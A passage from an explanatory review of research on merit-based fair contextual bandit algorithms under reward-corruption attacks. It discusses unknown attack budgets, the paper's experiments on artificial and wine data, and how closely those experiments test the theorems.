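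At that rate, protection can be worth the lost reward. Suppose an unprotected learner explores for 600 of a million rounds. An attacker who subtracts 1.25 from each of about 300 results, a total of 375, can make it stop choosing the better arm for half of all viewers, which loses about 250,000 in reward. Protection against a budget of 375 takes 96,000 rounds of random choice, which lose about 24,000. An operator who cared only about reward would accept that loss if the chance of such an attack were above roughly one in ten.

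Zhang and Wang replaced γ with 4 and κ with 2 in their simulations with artificial data. In the two-arm example, four rounds per unit of budget would be too few. Each arm would have 2C results after exploration, so the attacker could subtract 0.5 from every result of arm 1. The arm's fitted reward would be about x − 0.5, and with h = 1/4 the screen would drop the arm for every x below 0.375, including the viewers between 0 and 0.375 for whom it is better. The simulations use different problems and specific attacks, so a constant of 4 may work there, but the fairness theorem doesn't cover that choice.

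The theoretical constants are so large mainly for reasons other than tampering. In the same two-arm problem, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the formula for C_a gives about 170 trillion rounds for each unit of log T even with no attacker. For smooth rewards, a power of log T sets the length of the first epoch without protection. With protection, the length is at least of order C times that power. In the two earlier examples with a million rounds, that power of log T equals about 2,600 and nearly 7 million.

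### What if the operator does not know the budget?

Both protected algorithms need C as an input. If the operator sets it too high, the learner chooses at random for longer than necessary. If it is too low, the fairness guarantee no longer holds, and the problem may not show up in the regret.

No moderate value of C is safe on platforms where fake accounts supply a fixed share of all feedback, because C then grows in proportion to T and regret of order C is linear in T. In the two-arm example, exploring for 256C rounds would take up the entire run once C reached about 0.4% of T.

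Research on regret alone has produced algorithms that don't need to know C, though they usually have more regret. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) presents two versions of an algorithm for linear rewards. The extra regret is proportional to C for the version that knows C, and to C² for the version that doesn't. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that both are close to the best possible in general. With C = 200 and constants of 1, not knowing C raises the extra regret from 200 to 40,000.

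The pattern is the same without contexts. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who sees the learner's choice before changing the reward, as Zhang and Wang's attacker does. For a known budget, they proved a regret bound of order

$$\frac{K}{\Delta}\log T + KC$$

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best arms. They also proved a bound of order √(KTC), apart from logarithmic factors, which is useful when Δ is tiny. For an unknown budget, their bound is of order √(KT) + KC². With two arms, a million rounds and C = 200, the part that depends on C alone rises from 400 to 80,000. Wang and colleagues also showed that this attacker is harder to resist than one who has to commit to a change before the learner chooses.

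Varied contexts can remove the penalty. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that if contexts are diverse enough, a greedy learner, which always picks the arm with the highest estimate, is robust without knowing C. Differences among viewers provide the variety that would otherwise come from exploration. But a greedy learner favours an arm even when its estimate is only slightly higher, so it breaks the fairness rule even without an attack.

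*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) takes another approach, in which the learner tries different guesses for C. The guesses are 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling until they pass 2KT, which makes 24 guesses for two arms and a million rounds. The learner divides the run into blocks and restarts a version of LinUCB in each one, with more exploration for larger guesses. A second bandit algorithm, Exp3, learns which guess to use.

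This method would not protect a fair learner from a covert attack. Exp3 scores each guess by the reward it brings, and a covert attack leaves reward almost unchanged, so a guess that is too low would score about as well as a safe one. Exp3 also keeps trying every guess from time to time, and a single unfair round violates uniform fairness.

A 2024 version of Zuo's paper on small-budget attacks against UCB adds defences based on smoothed responses. These make an arm's chance of selection change gradually with its estimated reward, so a small false change in the estimate cannot switch all the exposure from one arm to another. However, even a gradual rule is unfair to tied arms under uniform merit-based fairness, because their estimates almost always differ a little by chance and the rule would turn that difference into unequal probabilities.

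An unknown attack budget C is harder to handle when the learner must be uniformly fair than when it only needs low regret. In the earlier example, an attacker could make an arm that earns −x look like one that earns x by using about 0.5 units of budget per round. A learner that favours either arm in round t is therefore relying on C being less than about t/2. If C could be anything up to T, the learner could never safely favour an arm and would have to choose at random for the whole run.

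Zhang and Wang suggest replacing C with an upper estimate that changes over time, but leave its guarantees to future work. If the estimate in round t were √t and κ were 1, the corruption term in the threshold would be 1/√t. This is smaller than the noise term, so the wider threshold would reduce reward only slightly. But the estimate would not reach 200 until round 40,000. An attacker with a budget of 200 could cause unfairness before then, and if the screen dropped an arm for some viewers in that time, the learner would never choose it for them again.

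## What did the experiments test?

Zhang and Wang ran four experiments on their fair learners and the protected versions, two with artificial data and two with data about wine. One experiment in each pair included an attacker. The attacks reduced both fairness and reward, so they are examples of the destructive attack. Neither v1 nor the revised paper reports a test of the covert attack.

The experiments measured regret and the number of unfair rounds. A round counts as unfair if, for the context that arose, the learner was more likely to choose one arm than another that was at least as good. Uniform fairness is stricter because it also covers contexts that did not arise. All results below are averages over ten runs.

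### Artificial data without an attacker

The linear problem has ten arms and ten context variables, each variable drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. An arm's reward rises by 2 for each unit of its own variable and by 1 for each unit of the next, and falls by 1 for each unit of the previous one. Each arm is therefore best in a different part of the context space. The noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

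The smooth problem has four arms and two context variables. Each arm has a point where its average reward reaches 1, and the reward falls off smoothly with distance from that point.

Zhang and Wang compared the fair linear learner with a greedy learner, a UCB learner and the OLS bandit, which tries every arm at scheduled times and otherwise follows its estimates. They compared the fair smooth learner with a simplified version of the algorithm by Hu and colleagues, because the full version takes too much computation. They used random choice as a benchmark.

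| Learner, 5,000 rounds | Regret | Unfair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: fair | 425 | 12 |
| Linear: UCB | 319 | 352 |
| Linear: greedy | 625 | 785 |
| Linear: OLS bandit | 853 | 1,083 |
| Linear: random | 11,413 | 0 |
| Smooth: fair | 345 | 0.1 |
| Smooth: ordinary | 413 | 939 |
| Smooth: random | 2,083 | 0 |

Fairness sacrificed little reward in these experiments. The fair linear learner lost more reward than UCB but less than the other two, and it had far fewer unfair rounds than any of the three. The fair smooth learner had only one unfair round across all ten runs.

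Exploration accounted for roughly 390 of the fair linear learner's total regret of 425. The learner chose at random for about 170 rounds, losing about 2.28 per round.

### Artificial data with an attacker

The attacked trials used the same problems, with a budget of 200 over 10,000 rounds. In the linear trial, five of the ten arms were vulnerable. The attacker tried to replace a vulnerable arm's expected reward with −4 until the budget ran out. The true rewards average close to 0, so each change uses about 4 units of the budget, which allows about 50 false rewards, or 0.5% of all rounds. An attacker who acted at every opportunity would use up the budget within about 100 rounds, while the fair learner was still exploring.

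In the smooth trial, the attacker lowered the expected rewards of two of the four arms to −0.1, slightly below any true average. Each change uses about 0.53 units of the budget when the learner chooses at random, so the budget is enough for about 375 false rewards.

| Learner, 10,000 rounds | Regret | Unfair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: protected fair | 2,771 | 446 |
| Linear: fair | 7,069 | 4,752 |
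| Linear: UCB | 3,525 | 3,902 |
| Linear: greedy | 5,192 | 5,054 |
| Linear: OLS bandit | 6,674 | 5,575 |
| Linear: random | 22,860 | 0 |
| Smooth: protected fair | 1,383 | 148 |
| Smooth: fair | 1,933 | 3,043 |
| Smooth: ordinary | 1,635 | 2,995 |
| Smooth: random | 4,162 | 0 |

The fairness rule gave no protection by itself. The plain fair linear learner was unfair in almost half of all rounds, about the rate expected if it had stopped choosing the five vulnerable arms. UCB did better on both fairness and regret. The fair learner's regret varied widely between runs (standard deviation 2,121), so its average was not clearly worse than the OLS bandit's.

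The protected linear learner had the lowest regret of the learning algorithms and about a tenth as many unfair rounds as the plain fair one. But about 2,250 of its total regret of 2,771 came from the first 985 rounds, when it chose at random, and it would have lost that much even without an attacker. Zhang and Wang did not report a run of the protected learners on clean data, which would have measured the full loss from using protection when there is no attack.

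The smooth results come closest to the idea behind the covert attack. The protected learner had only 15% less regret than the ordinary one but 95% fewer unfair rounds, so an operator comparing regret alone would miss most of the difference. The attack was still visible in the fair learner's regret, which reached 1,933. Even if its clean regret of 345 had doubled to 690 along with the horizon, the regret under attack would be nearly three times as high.

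### Choosing agents for wine

The third and fourth experiments used a public dataset of 6,497 wines. It gives 11 chemical measurements and a tasters' score from 0 to 10 for each wine (Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues, *Wine Quality*, 2009). The wines come from Portugal's Vinho Verde region, and most scored 5 or 6 (*Wine Quality Prediction with Ensemble Trees*, 2025).

The data include no selling prices or brands, as the documentation in *wine_quality* points out, so Zhang and Wang had to invent the profits. In their trial, a broker receives one wine per round and assigns it to an economy, mid-range or premium agent. If the wine's score is q, the agents earn

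$$y_{\text{economy}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{q-6}}, \qquad y_{\text{premium}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(q-6)}}, \qquad y_{\text{mid}} = y_{\text{economy}} \times y_{\text{premium}}$$

For a wine with a score of 5, the reward is 1.46 with the economy agent, 0.79 with the mid-range agent and 0.54 with the premium agent. For a score of 7, it is 0.54 with the economy agent, 0.79 with the mid-range agent and 1.46 with the premium agent. For a score of 6, it is exactly 1 with all three. The learner receives the wine's 11 chemical measurements but not its score. For the smooth learners, a neural network first reduced these measurements to three numbers.

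The attacker set the recorded rewards of the economy and premium agents to zero while the budget lasted, which made the mid-range agent look best. The attacker had the same budget against every learner, but the revised paper does not state its size.

| Learner | Regret, no attack | Unfair rounds, no attack | Regret, attack | Unfair rounds, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: protected fair | – | – | 1,775 | 251 |
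| Linear: fair | 1,077 | 168 | 2,737 | 3,409 |
| Linear: UCB | 667 | 693 | 2,770 | 3,640 |
| Linear: greedy | 944 | 1,029 | 2,782 | 3,660 |
| Linear: OLS bandit | 915 | 956 | 2,779 | 3,654 |
| Linear: random | 2,147 | 0 | 2,147 | 0 |
| Smooth: protected fair | – | – | 1,620 | 239 |
| Smooth: fair | 764 | 135 | 2,606 | 2,895 |
| Smooth: ordinary | 1,001 | 912 | 1,979 | 2,156 |
| Smooth: random | 2,154 | 0 | 2,151 | 0 |

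Fairness increased regret more here than in the artificial linear problem. Without an attack, the fair linear learner had 62% more regret than UCB, but only a quarter as many unfair rounds.

Under attack, every unprotected linear learner did worse than random choice because of how the invented profits were set. The economy and premium agents' profits always add up to 2, so at least one of them earns 1 or more. The mid-range agent never earns more than 1, so it is never strictly the best choice. Sending it every wine would give a regret of about 2,783, nearly the same as the attacked greedy learner's regret of 2,782.

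The protected learners did only a little better than random choice. The linear learner had 83% of random choice's regret, and the smooth learner had 75%.

### Why the wine trials ignored small gaps

In the wine trials, Zhang and Wang did not count a preference between two agents as unfair if the agents' rewards differed by less than 0.01. They reasoned that a difference this small, on a scale from 0 to 2, might reflect imprecise scoring instead of real merit.

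A rule like this leaves out ties and near-ties, the comparisons a covert attack exploits. In this dataset, it leaves out only exact ties. The wine scores are whole numbers from 3 to 9, according to OpenML, a public repository of datasets. At those scores, the smallest nonzero gap between any two agents is about 0.086, so the rule affects only wines with a score of 6, where all three agents tie.

There are 2,836 such wines, 44% of the total. Only rounds with the other 3,661 wines could count as unfair, and the attacked greedy learner was unfair in an average of 3,660 of them.

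It is reasonable not to count these ties, because the learner has no access to the score and cannot distinguish a wine that will score 6 from a similar one that will score 5. Removing the rule would penalise learners for preferences that the measurements may justify. The trial still wouldn't test the covert attack, because that attack also takes wines away from agents who would earn more from them.

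### How well the trials fit the theorems

Unfairness without lost reward, which defines the covert attack in its pure form, could not occur in any of the four experiments. A round counts as unfair when the learner favours an arm over another that is at least as good. Exact ties have zero probability in the artificial problems and do not count in the wine trials, so the favoured arm in an unfair round is always strictly worse, and the round loses reward on average.

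The linear attack also differs from the one in the proof of the destructive attack. In the proof, the attacker subtracts a constant from every exploration reward of one arm. Here the constant would be about 13 and the arm would have about 18 trials, for a total reduction of about 240. The attacker in the experiment instead spread a budget of 200 over five arms and recorded the same low value whatever the context. This cruder attack still succeeded, which suggests that the weakness does not depend on the proof's exact construction.

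The trials used one horizon, 10,000 rounds, and one budget, so they do not test how the required budget grows with the horizon. Zhang and Wang describe the attacked fair smooth learner's regret as roughly linear over those rounds. By the theorem, a polylogarithmic budget is enough as the horizon increases, but checking that would take a series of longer runs.

The trials also do not test the fairness guarantee for the protected linear learner, because the theorem does not cover the small constants used in the simulations. The guarantee allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one unfair round at this horizon, whereas the learner averaged 446 unfair rounds. The wine problem also falls outside the linear theorems because they assume that each arm is clearly the best for some share of contexts, and the mid-range agent never is.

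The results for the protected smooth learner are also in doubt, because they probably describe only one of the paper's two versions of the algorithm. The revised paper changed the formulas for epoch length, neighbourhood size and the threshold for dropping arms. With β′ = 5 and the budget of 200, the first epoch lasts about 2,730 rounds under v1's formula and about 830 under the revised one. Yet both versions of the paper report the same average regret, 1,382.96, and the same average number of unfair rounds, 147.70, which two such different schedules would be unlikely to produce.

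### A trial that would isolate the covert attack

A test of the covert attack needs a known group of contexts in which two arms tie exactly, such as the one in the earlier example with creators A and B. The experimenter would run the fair smooth learner twice on the same sequence of viewers, once on clean data and once with the 60 false records.

Each pair of runs should produce two charts, one of cumulative regret and one of A's share of views among the indifferent viewers. If the attack works as the theorem describes, the two regret curves will stay close together, while A's share will stay near one half in the clean run and fall to almost zero in the attacked one. The count of unfair rounds must include exact ties.

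The experimenter should also check that the regret chart can show a small loss. Suppose B's finish rate in the group were 45% instead of 50%, with everything else unchanged. An attack that excluded A would then lose the platform about 980 finished videos over the remaining 98,000 rounds, compared with about 490 if the learner kept splitting the group's views equally. If the regret curves were visibly apart in this version, their closeness in the tied version would be more convincing.

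Repeating the trial at longer horizons would test the claim about the budget. The same trial could also include the protected learner. If that learner's budget is set to at least the number of false views, A's share should stay near one half.
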